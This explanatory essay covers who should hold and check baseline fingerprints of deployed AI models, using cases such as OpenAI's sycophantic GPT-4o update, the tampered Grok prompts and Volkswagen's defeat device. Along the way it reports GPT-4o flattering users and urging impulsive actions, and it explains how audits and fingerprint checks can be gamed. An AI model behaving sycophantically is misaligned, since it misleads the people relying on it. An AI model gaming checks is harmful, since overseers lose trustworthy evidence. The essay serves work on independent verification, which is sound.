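# Who should hold and verify the baseline fingerprint of a deployed AI model

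## What a baseline fingerprint is and who takes part in checking it

A baseline fingerprint is a compact record that identifies an AI model at an agreed moment, such as the day it passed a safety audit. Someone later compares this record with the model the public is using to check whether the model has changed. Software publishers have long done something similar for ordinary programs. They publish a short value computed from the program's file, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute the value and check that it matches. This is harder with AI models because most users never receive a file. The model runs on another organisation's computers, and users see only the text it returns.

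If the company that runs the model also keeps the baseline and compares the model against it, anyone relying on a report of "no change" has to trust that company. The value of the check depends on who does each job and what the record covers.

### One name, many configurations

A person who selects "GPT-4o" in a menu is using a system with many parts. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list them: the weights (the numbers produced by training that hold what the model has learned), one or more system prompts (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), tools that fetch documents, filters against misuse, settings, serving software and hardware. Together these make up the configuration. Providers update the parts on their own schedules, often without changing the public name.

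OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how quickly this can happen. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, people using "GPT-4o" had used at least three configurations: the old model, the new one, and the new one with a revised prompt. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

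OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Nothing in its account suggests it was trying to hide anything, and users noticed this change without special equipment. But Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

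Many providers offer dated version names for customers who want a model that doesn't change. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), developers rely on these names to avoid surprises in their products, researchers rely on them to repeat experiments, and regulators assess a model once and assume that the provider keeps serving it. None of these groups has a practical way to confirm that the provider is still serving the same model.

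OpenAI attached a label called "system_fingerprint" to responses from one of its interfaces and told developers to treat a new value as a sign that something had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 of these labels for each of six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings throughout. The most stable dated version returned 37 different values, and the most common value appeared in only 18.8% of responses. These values do not necessarily represent 37 sets of weights, since much of the variation may come from requests going to different servers, and OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers. The label is still no use as a baseline, because it changes so often and the provider alone decides what it means.

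### Digests and behavioural fingerprints

A baseline can record the model's files or its behaviour, and the two approaches fail in different places.

A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from a file. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a different one. Comparing two digests therefore shows whether two files are identical, without statistics or judgement. However, a digest carries no information about the model's behaviour, so the comparison cannot distinguish a trivial correction from a complete retraining.

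A digest also can't detect changes outside the files it was computed from. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains three faults that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. According to InfoQ's (2025) summary, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, misconfigured servers corrupted the output of several models for days, and a latent compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. All three faults were in the systems around the model, so a digest of the weights would presumably have matched throughout. A verifier can extend the digest to the system prompt, the settings and the serving code, which will catch more changes but also raise more alarms over routine maintenance.

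To make a behavioural fingerprint, the verifier sends the model a fixed set of prompts, called probes, and stores a statistical summary of the answers. The summary has to describe the spread of answers to each probe, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and, as *DistDNA* (2026) stresses, the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring system that makes 800 short requests for each fingerprint, keeps the first fingerprint as the baseline and takes a new one every few hours.

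This method needs no files or cooperation from the provider, and it can detect a change in any part of the configuration if the change shows in the answers. It yields a probability, so someone has to decide how much difference counts. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) makes that decision explicit through a tolerance setting, which a development team might set high and a regulator might set at zero.

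The tolerance for harmless variation is limited. In December 2025, the system that Leshin and colleagues built flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm correctly indicated a change but could not show whether it mattered.

The opposite error, where the fingerprint matches even though the model has changed, is worse for safety. A behavioural fingerprint covers only the behaviour that its probes bring out. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update were quality tests rather than fingerprints, but they had a similar gap. The results generally looked good, yet OpenAI admits that none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Matching answers also prove little if the provider knows the probes and has tuned the new configuration to answer them as before.

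### Who does what

Every arrangement for checking a model involves four roles. The monitored party is the organisation whose changes to the model the check is meant to detect. The holder stores the baseline and can produce it when needed. The verifier compares the running model with the baseline and reports the result. The relying party is the user, regulator or customer who acts on that report.

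One organisation can fill several roles. *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme for image classifiers in which the model's owner takes a behavioural fingerprint before uploading the model to a cloud company. A secure server stores the fingerprint, and any client can fetch it and test the service. The cloud company is the monitored party, whoever runs the server is the holder, and the client is both verifier and relying party. A single wrong answer counts as proof of a change because these classifiers, unlike most chatbots, always give the same label to the same image. Wang and colleagues chose not to rely on a hash reported by the cloud company, since a dishonest company could report a false one.

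Whether the developer should be the holder depends on whose changes the check is for.

| Case | Monitored party | Verifier | Relying party | Developer as holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A host serves another company's open-weight model | The host | The developer, a customer or an outside tester | The host's customers | Suitable |
| An intruder or employee tampers with a developer's model | Whoever can reach the developer's systems | The developer's security staff, preferably with an outsider | The developer and its users | Partly suitable |
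| A developer changes its own closed model | The developer | An auditor, regulator or outside tester | Users, customers and regulators | Poorly suited |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and other companies, called hosts, run the model and sell access to it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing* that a host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or train the model further, possibly without telling customers. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which hosts offer a model) for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not fit the weights Meta had released.

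The developer is a natural holder of the baseline fingerprint because it knows what it released and gains nothing by hiding a host's faults. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, now publishes reference scores and most of its test suite, which amounts to a coarse behavioural fingerprint. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it explains that users kept reporting odd test scores, that many of these came from wrong settings, and that it then found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts.

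Moonshot is not neutral, though. It sells access to the same models, takes its reference scores from its own service, and promotes that service alongside the comparison in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. But the weights are public, so a sceptical host can run the tests on its own copy, which Kimi estimates takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

On 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. In February, an employee had added an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that the employee had not asked anyone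 for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Users caught the February change because they could read the prompt. A digest of the weights would have missed both changes, but comparing a digest of the approved prompt with one of the prompt in use would have exposed them immediately.

A developer in this position wants to find the culprit and has access to every part of the system, which makes it a better verifier than any outsider. But if the developer also holds the baseline on the same systems as its review process, someone who can evade the review may also be able to reach the baseline. The company also decides how to describe the change afterwards. VentureBeat noted that xAI had given no names and no technical detail about how the edit got through. The company's account may be complete, but without their own record, outsiders could not distinguish tampering from a decision the company later regretted.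 A second copy of the baseline, held outside the company, would largely address these problems.

When a developer changes its own closed model, it is both the party being monitored and the only one with the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who examines a model before release and then needs to know whether the version on sale is the one that passed. Regulators have the same problem after an incident. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy.

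An outsider has few ways to check a hosted model without the provider's help. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and observed that statistical checks need reference weights to establish a model's identity. Without the weights, a customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones, which may reveal drift but cannot show that the service originally ran the audited model. Cryptographic and hardware methods can do better, but every one that Zhou and colleagues examined requires the provider to take part. If the developer also holds the baseline, it could change the model and then record a new baseline to match, and the comparison would show no difference. It might do this simply to save computing costs or avoid a second audit.

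The cases describe relationships, and one company can appear in more than one of them. Moonshot is a reasonable choice to hold the baseline for checks on other hosts, but a poor choice for checks on its own service. When Leshin and colleagues found Moonshot's own endpoint fully stable in November 2025, they used their own baseline, which made the finding stronger evidence than the same claim from Moonshot.

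### Protection against alteration and against reading

"Protecting the baseline" can mean preventing changes to it or keeping it secret, and a digest of the weights needs only the first. Anyone who can replace the old value with a new one can make a changed model appear unchanged. The digest can be public because nobody can rebuild the weights from it, and publication makes a quiet replacement much harder once many people have copies. Commitments and transparency logs strengthen this protection by fixing a value publicly at a given time.

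The stored answers in a behavioural fingerprint need the same protection against alteration. The probes need it too, and the monitored party must not read them. Wang and colleagues found that an older fingerprinting method lost much of its accuracy once an adversary could recognise the test samples. Their own scheme is meant to keep working after disclosure by generating samples that look ordinary and preparing far more of them than any one check uses.

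If the probes are secret, outsiders cannot repeat the check and have to trust the verifier. Ristea and Mavroudis propose dividing the probes into a public set, which anyone can use, and a private set, which the verifier changes over time. If only the private probes show a change, the provider has probably adapted to the public set.

Each check also reveals some of the secret probes, because the verifier must send them to the monitored party's servers. Those probes are difficult to replace, since each new one needs a baseline answer that only the original model can supply. Unless the verifier will have access to that model again, the holder has to collect a large reserve of probes and answers when it takes the baseline, and use it slowly. A developer can keep a copy of its own model's digest without weakening the check, but the secret probes would be useless if the developer had a copy of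 them.

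## Why a baseline kept by the developer proves little about the developer

To decide whether a model has changed, a verifier needs a baseline, an observation of the running model and a rule for how much difference counts. The checking procedure in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which builds behavioural fingerprints from answers a single word or word fragment long, uses all three. The verifier first collects reference answers from "a trusted deployment" of the model. Later it sends a selection of probes to the service under test, several times each, and counts how often each answer comes back. For every probe it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the old and new frequencies, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. The score *s* is the average over the probes:

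*s* = average of JSD(reference answers, current answers)

The verifier accepts that the service is running the claimed model if *s* is at most a threshold τ. Lowering τ lets fewer changed models pass but causes more false alarms about unchanged ones.

The calculation works the same way whoever supplies the inputs. If the reference answers came from the wrong model, a low score shows only that the service matches the wrong model. When a developer checks its own closed model, it supplies the reference answers, the current answers and the threshold. The argument against relying on its report runs as follows:

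1. The verdict depends on the baseline, the observation and the decision rule.
2. The developer controls all three.
3. The developer sometimes has a reason to hide a change.
4. A developer that is hiding a change can therefore issue the same report of "no change" as a developer that has changed nothing.
5. So the report is no evidence against a change that the developer wants to hide.

This conclusion doesn't imply that the developer is lying. Honest developers also report "no change", so the report isn't a sign of guilt. The conclusion also doesn't cover accidents, because a developer that has broken its own model by mistake wants to know, and its own baseline may well catch the fault. Outsiders can usually believe a developer that reports a change, since it gains little by inventing one.

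The claim that the developer has complete control is the easiest part of the argument to challenge. Employees leak information, users keep their own records, and some tests reach the developer's servers without its knowledge. If control is incomplete, the report carries some information.

### Four points of influence

The developer chooses which model and configuration to record as the baseline, and when. If someone has tampered with the model before then, or the developer records a different model from the one that passed the audit, every later comparison will use the wrong baseline.

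A developer that keeps the only copy of the baseline on its own systems can overwrite it later, unless it published a commitment to the baseline on the day it was recorded.

The developer controls what a verifier can observe of a hosted model, because outsiders reach the model only through an interface that the developer operates. In research on fairness audits, *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an audit through a single such interface supports conclusions about the interface but not about the platform behind it. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a platform running a large model can always pass such an audit with little loss of accuracy, and recommends that regulators get more access than the interface provides.

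Developers have good reasons to update their models, so every baseline eventually needs to be replaced. If the developer alone decides when to replace it, the developer can call an unwelcome change a routine update and make the changed model the new baseline. The developer can also keep treating a new configuration as the same model. Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish this from swapping one model for another, because the provider does not consider it a swap.

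The decision rule is easier to address because a developer can publish its threshold in advance and outsiders can judge whether it is reasonable. The four points of influence are harder to address because the developer needs only one of them. For example, a developer that publishes a digest of the audited weights on the first day can no longer alter that record. But if it also computes the digest of the running model, it can report the published value while serving a different model.

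### The label that OpenAI attaches to its answers

OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" shows what outsiders can learn from a record that only the provider makes and interprets. Ristea and Mavroudis call it the most detailed mechanism of its kind now available. They collected 69,600 of these labels over two months under six model names, sending requests in batches of 100 from a single American account. They kept settings constant, including the seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, so any variation in the label came from OpenAI's side.

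The number of different values ranged from 37, for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, to 223, for the undated name "gpt-4.1". Even the dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different values, the most common of which appeared in only 8.4% of responses.

The 163 labels need not correspond to 163 sets of weights. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the label as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options, so two servers with the same weights can return different labels. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it might update the numerical settings of its infrastructure a few times a year. Those updates alone cannot account for dozens of labels in two months, so differences between servers are the more likely explanation.

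The labels are not random, however, and evidently contain information about how OpenAI routes requests. "gpt-4o" and the version dated August 2024 shared 121 values, 94% of those the dated version returned. This fits OpenAI's documented practice of sending requests for "gpt-4o" to that version. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no values with any other name.

An unchanged label would not prove that the weights were the same, because nobody outside OpenAI has the files and settings needed to recompute the label.

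The provider can also withdraw the record. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for the interface that returns the label, now marks the label as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI's newer Responses interface doesn't include it. Yet OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide still recommends the label for tracking changes on the company's side. A researcher whose monitoring system relied on the label would have to start again with another record.

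### An audit repeated a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a fairness audit still described a hosted model after a year. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models act as venture capital investors. Each read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, giving 216 combinations of gender, origin and education. Facchini ran each combination 25 times per model and repeated the exercise with the models available in September and October 2026. In the final round, every model also judged five other pitches. The three rounds covered 13 months and 248,400 calls.

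By the second round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models still available in the same way, under the same dated name. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn the DeepSeek model from the service Facchini used.

Facchini compared nine effects of the founder's background on the amount that GPT-4.1 invested in 2025 and in September 2026. Taken together, the effects differed between the two dates (p = 0.005, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 attempts). The advantage for graduates of elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 over founders with White American names in 2025, and none a year later. Facchini repeated the test five weeks after that and found no detectable difference from the September 2026 results.

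This is moderate evidence that something behind the name had changed. None of the nine effects individually passed the strictest test after correction for multiple comparisons. Facchini formed the hypothesis after collecting both years' data, and ran each 2026 model only twice on the original pitch, so the normal variation between runs remains uncertain. The 2025 responses also came without a record of which model had answered. Facchini had kept the prompt files and their hash, and could therefore show that the prompts were identical to the byte. No outsider had an equivalent record for GPT-4.1, and the answers alone cannot show whether OpenAI had changed the weights or only the way it served them.

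Facchini also reviewed what providers promise, using 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and contracts of Together AI and the five companies whose models appeared in the tests. For models in general release, the promised notice before retirement ranged from none at Google to six months at OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic promises 60 days in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and all reserve the right to change or discontinue the service.

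Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in two cases, and in both the provider gave less than it had promised. Mistral gave three months instead of six. OpenAI also gave three months instead of six, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the dated GPT-4.1 model in January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason.

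Changes are harder to follow when no model is retired. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nothing in the responses would alert a customer to the switch. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about dated versions, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. One person coded the passages with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better terms in private. Still, the public documents leave the timing of almost every change to the provider. This is not evidence that any of these companies hid a change.

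### How much a report of "no change" is worth

An example with invented figures makes the effect of the developer's control easier to see. Suppose there is a 10% chance the developer has made a hidden change, and an independent check catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm on 5% of unchanged models.

Out of 1,000 models in this situation, 100 have changed and 900 have not. The independent check misses 10 of the changed models and correctly passes 855 of the unchanged ones, so it reports "no change" 865 times. For a customer who receives one of these reports, the chance of a hidden change falls from 10% to 10/865, or about 1.2%.

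Now suppose the developer runs the check and can always make a report on a changed model look like an honest report on an unchanged one. The check then returns "no change" for 95 of the 100 changed models, the same 95% rate as for unchanged models. The chance of a hidden change after such a report is 95/(95 + 855), or 10%, the same as before the check, so the customer has learned nothing from the report.

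Real cases probably lie between these extremes. If the developer can disguise half of its hidden changes, the check returns "no change" for 47.5 of the 50 disguised changes and 5 of the other 50. The chance of a hidden change after a "no change" result is then 52.5/907.5, or about 5.8%. The table extends this calculation and adds a better check, which catches 99% of changes.

| Share of hidden changes the developer can disguise | Chance of a hidden change after "no change", if the check catches 90% | The same, if the check catches 99% |
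|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Better detection helps a great deal when the developer can't interfere, but hardly at all when the developer can disguise half of its changes. Disguising even one change in ten cancels most of the benefit of replacing the ordinary check with the better one. Money spent on a more sensitive fingerprint is therefore largely wasted until someone other than the developer controls the baseline and the observation.

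### Whether law, reputation and insiders make up for it

Several things might make a developer's own report more trustworthy than these figures suggest, but only by lowering either the 10% starting chance or the share of changes the developer can disguise.

Legal liability mainly affects the starting chance. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about compliance with the framework. A manager who has to sign a statement of "no change" under such a law has a personal reason to check that it is true.

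The protection has gaps. The law's text, as reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits "catastrophic risk" to certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false statement about a cheaper version of a chatbot would normally fall outside this definition, unless the developer's framework had promised to keep serving the audited model. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An investigator could demand the developer's internal records but would first need some reason to suspect a change, which is hard to find if the developer holds the only baseline.

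Reputation has a similar weakness. A company that hides a change to an audited model could lose far more than a million dollars, but only if someone catches it. Financial fraud is a rough comparison. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) studied American companies after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of the large listed ones. Its former clients then had new auditors and intense attention from journalists and investors. The paper compared how often earlier misconduct came to light at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%.

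The companies that were caught lost around 25% of their equity value on average. Even so, an estimated 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in any given year. (The 10% in the worked example is unrelated.) The cases are alleged frauds that ended in settlements, and financial accounts from around 2000 are weak evidence about AI companies. But most of the misconduct stayed hidden even though those companies had outside auditors and faced heavy losses. Reputation probably discourages changes that users would notice within days, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, but it offers less protection against a subtle change in a rarely tested behaviour.

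Whistleblowers may reduce the share of changes that the developer can disguise, because retraining a model involves many people, any of whom might object to a false report. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* describes protection for employees who disclose a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Contractors may not have the same protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes them among those protected, but the California State Assembly lists their removal among the amendments.

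An edit to a system prompt may involve only one or two people, as it did at xAI, so there may be nobody to object. An employee who does come forward needs evidence. Comparing the model with a baseline held by an outsider could confirm the employee's account. Otherwise, it is the employee's word against records that the employer controls.

Another fair objection is that most changes are harmless. Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance, safety improvements and gradual rollouts as the normal reasons for a model to change under a fixed name, and deliberate concealment as a separate threat. If only one hidden change in ten matters, the starting chance of a hidden change that matters is 1% instead of 10%. A customer using the model to draft emails might reasonably accept the developer's word at that point. But the developer's report is still no more informative. An independent check that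 found no change would reduce the 1% to about 0.1%, while a clean report from a developer who can always hide a change would leave it at 1%. For a regulator responsible for a model with hundreds of millions of users, that difference may justify an independent check. The developer and the auditor may also disagree about what is harmless. A change in serving that looks like maintenance to an engineer could alter the behaviour that a fairness audit measured.

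The last objection, that developers need their own baseline to protect themselves against intruders, is correct. A developer whose weights someone has altered wants an accurate answer, as xAI did after the edits to Grok's prompt. SB 53 also gives developers a legal reason to keep a baseline. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists unauthorised modification of model weights that results in death or bodily injury among the incidents that developers must report. A developer can hardly recognise such a modification without a trustworthy record of the original weights.

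This justifies keeping a copy inside the company, but that copy gives customers less assurance, because a developer that discovers tampering may prefer to fix it quietly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But they must report tampering only if it causes serious harm. If the developer finds and reverses the change before then, customers may never learn that they had used an altered model.

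## Recording the baseline from the right model

Moving the baseline out of the developer's hands helps only if the new holder has a record of the right model. A customer who hears that a fingerprint matches may draw any of three conclusions:

- The model is unchanged since someone recorded the baseline.
- The model is the one that passed the audit.
- The model is safe.

A match is evidence that the deployed model is the one whose fingerprint was recorded, within the limits of what the fingerprint covers. It shows that this is also the audited model only if an independent auditor took the fingerprint from the model under test, or if there is evidence the developer could not have forged that the fingerprint came from that model. A match alone never shows that the model is safe, because the evidence for safety depends on what the audit tested and how well.

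A better fingerprint can add only a little support for the last two conclusions. Suppose a customer is 99% sure that the model is unchanged, 90% sure that the auditor tested the recorded model, and 80% sure that a model which passes this audit is safe. The chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 71%. A perfect fingerprint would raise it to 72%, while a reliable witness to the recording would raise it to 79%.

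### Volkswagen: the approved software contained the deception

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a product can match its approved version and still be harmful. The company admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017. American regulators measured emissions on a test stand, using driving patterns published in advance. Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met the new limits and would also sell well, so from 2006 they developed software that recognised the official test. The emission controls worked properly during the test but much less effectively on the road. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with this software in the United States, starting with the first cars of model year 2009.

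To get permission to sell a car, Volkswagen had to submit test results, a description of the emission controls and a signed statement that the car complied. The regulators issued certificates based on these documents.

Suppose a regulator had also computed a digest of the engine software when it certified the first cars. Until the next software update, cars on the road would have matched the digest because they ran the same software that passed the test, but they would still have broken the emission limits every day.

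The digest would have had some value later, around 2014, when Volkswagen distributed an update that it described to regulators and customers as an improvement, but that also made the software better at recognising tests. The update would have changed the digest, giving regulators a reason to ask what was different. However, the repairs that regulators approved from 2017 onwards would also have changed the digest.

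A different kind of test exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University measured three cars' emissions on the road, and two emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In September 2015, the company admitted using the software. That month, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

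According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's civil complaint also alleged that the cars differed from the designs in Volkswagen's applications. An auditor should therefore record the baseline from the model itself, because the developer's description could leave out the part that matters.

### Llama 4 Maverick: the ranked model and the released model differed

Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many users assumed that its ranking applied to the public release, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

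Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one LMArena had ranked. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the long, heavily formatted answers and frequent emoticons in them. LMArena then added the released version to its ranking, and Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. A single post is weak evidence for the exact position, but the drop was evidently large.

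Meta may not have intended to mislead anyone. The ranked model had "Experimental" in its name, and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. The announcement also mentioned the experimental version, although a reader could easily miss what that implied.

Anyone who downloaded Maverick could have computed a digest and confirmed that they had exactly the files Meta released. But that match would not have shown whether the released model was the one ranked on LMArena, where users had voted on an experimental version. Checking that required a fingerprint of the experimental version. The published comparisons served as a rough behavioural fingerprint, because people could compare the answers in them with those of the released model. A digest would have settled the question on the day of release, but LMArena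 could have computed one only if Meta had handed over the experimental version's files.

LMArena measures popularity rather than safety, but the same thing can happen in a safety audit if the auditor accepts a model under one name and the developer later releases a different model under a similar name.

### A sound order of events

Volkswagen's engineers knew the official test before they designed the software, and Meta released a different model from the one that voters had judged. A fixed order of events guards against both problems:

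1. The developer commits to the model by publishing a value that fixes the complete configuration without revealing it.
2. The auditor draws fresh tests.
3. In a single session, the auditor runs the tests on the committed model and takes the fingerprint from it.
4. When the developer releases the model, the verifier compares it with this record.

The single session prevents the developer from presenting one model for the tests and another for the fingerprint. The auditor must also be able to confirm that the session used the committed model. If the developer hands over the files, the auditor can check them against the commitment and run the model on the auditor's own machines. If the developer wants to keep the files secret, the auditor can confirm the match using secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about secret data without revealing the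 data.

Changing the order weakens the record in different ways:

| Steps exchanged | What can go wrong | What the record no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and drawing of tests | The developer sees the tests and fits the model to them | That the model will do as well on new inputs |
| Drawing of tests and session | The auditor has to use old tests, which the developer may know | That the model will do as well on new inputs |
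| Commitment and session | The developer passes with one model and commits to another | That the committed model passed |
| Session and comparison | The auditor has no fingerprint yet, and later takes one from whatever the developer released | That the released model is the audited one |

Exchanging the final comparison with the commitment, or with the drawing of tests, combines several of these faults.

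If the auditor draws the tests after the commitment, nobody has to trust that the auditor kept them secret until then. Tests written beforehand would work just as well if nothing leaked.

This order is inconvenient for developers. If the audit finds a fault and the developer fixes it, the corrected model is a new model and needs a new commitment, new tests and another session. A developer close to a launch date will be tempted to treat the correction as too small to matter and release the corrected model under the old certificate. The final comparison would reveal the difference, but someone would then have to decide whether to delay the release.

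### Why the tests must be independent of the model

The strongest support for this order comes from cryptography. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes in which a developer proves to an auditor that a secret model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. The proof soundly establishes that the committed model achieved the stated result on the audit data, but an auditor wants to know how the model will perform on unseen data.

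Luck and colleagues found that a developer who knows the audit data beforehand can get a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that gets fewer than 30% of new cases right, even if the audited and deployed models are identical. They judged six of the nine published schemes they examined to be at least partly vulnerable. Several of the nine did not specify when the developer would see the audit data, or suggested using public data.

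Their remedy is to have the developer commit to the model before the auditor draws the data. They then prove how much a passed audit is worth. Take the case of accuracy, where *t* is the highest error rate the auditor wants to allow, *n* is the number of tests and *δ* is a margin for chance. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on the tests is at most *t* + *δ*. Two mistakes are possible: failing a model whose true error rate is within *t*, or passing one whose true error rate is above *t* + 2*δ*. The probability of each is at most

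2*e*^(−2*nδ*²)

With 10,000 tests and a margin of 2 percentage points, this comes to about 0.0007. If the limit is 5%, a model that passes almost certainly has a true error rate below 9%. With 40,000 tests, the auditor can halve the margin at the same level of confidence, which lowers that 9% bound to 7%. The formula assumes that the tests are independent of the model. If the developer has fitted the model to them, adding more tests from the same known set does not restore the guarantee.

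Luck and colleagues worked mainly with decision trees, a simple type of model, trained on tables of personal data such as income and credit records. They ran only preliminary experiments on neural networks, so we can't use the 99% and 30% figures to predict how badly a language model might behave. But the requirement for independence applies to any type of model. Luck and colleagues also argue that an auditor cannot safely reuse a test set once the developer has learned a substantial part of it. Each new audit therefore needs new tests, just as each check of a behavioural fingerprint uses up some of the secret probes.

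The guarantee concerns the average over the kind of data the auditor draws, so it offers little protection against rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, a random sample of 40,000 requests has about a 4% chance of including such a request. Even if it does, one extra error would hardly change the result.

The tests also have to resemble ordinary use. New driving patterns on the same test stand might not have caught Volkswagen, because its updated software could also detect the stand itself. The cars had to be tested on the road. Tests of a language model would similarly have to look like real customer requests, and an auditor can rarely be sure that they do.

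### Extending the record back into training

Recording a sound baseline starts with a finished model. An auditor may also want to know how the developer produced it, because some problems arise long before the model is finished. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend regularly comparing served models with reference hashes. This is much harder during training, because the weights change with every step and there is no fixed value to compare them with.

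One response is to record the model at many points in training instead of one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, together with details of the data and settings. Keeping a full record of every step would probably require too much storage.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would put part of this record outside the company. The working draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an agreement on AI between rival states. One illustrative rule would require developers to give at least one independent body commitments to all checkpoints and the training data used between them. These commitments would reveal nothing about the model's contents. The rule also covers the software that developers use to run a model, which a record of the weights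 alone would miss. No government has proposed the rule in this form.

A commitment to a checkpoint fixes what the checkpoint was but doesn't show whether the declared data produced it. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to fill this gap with a system that adds an entry to a signed record at every training step. The entry contains a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, a hash of the training program's internal state and a hash of the data used. Each entry also depends on the one before it, so nobody can later remove or replace one without detection. The system reruns randomly selected steps to check that the declared data and procedure lead to the recorded result.

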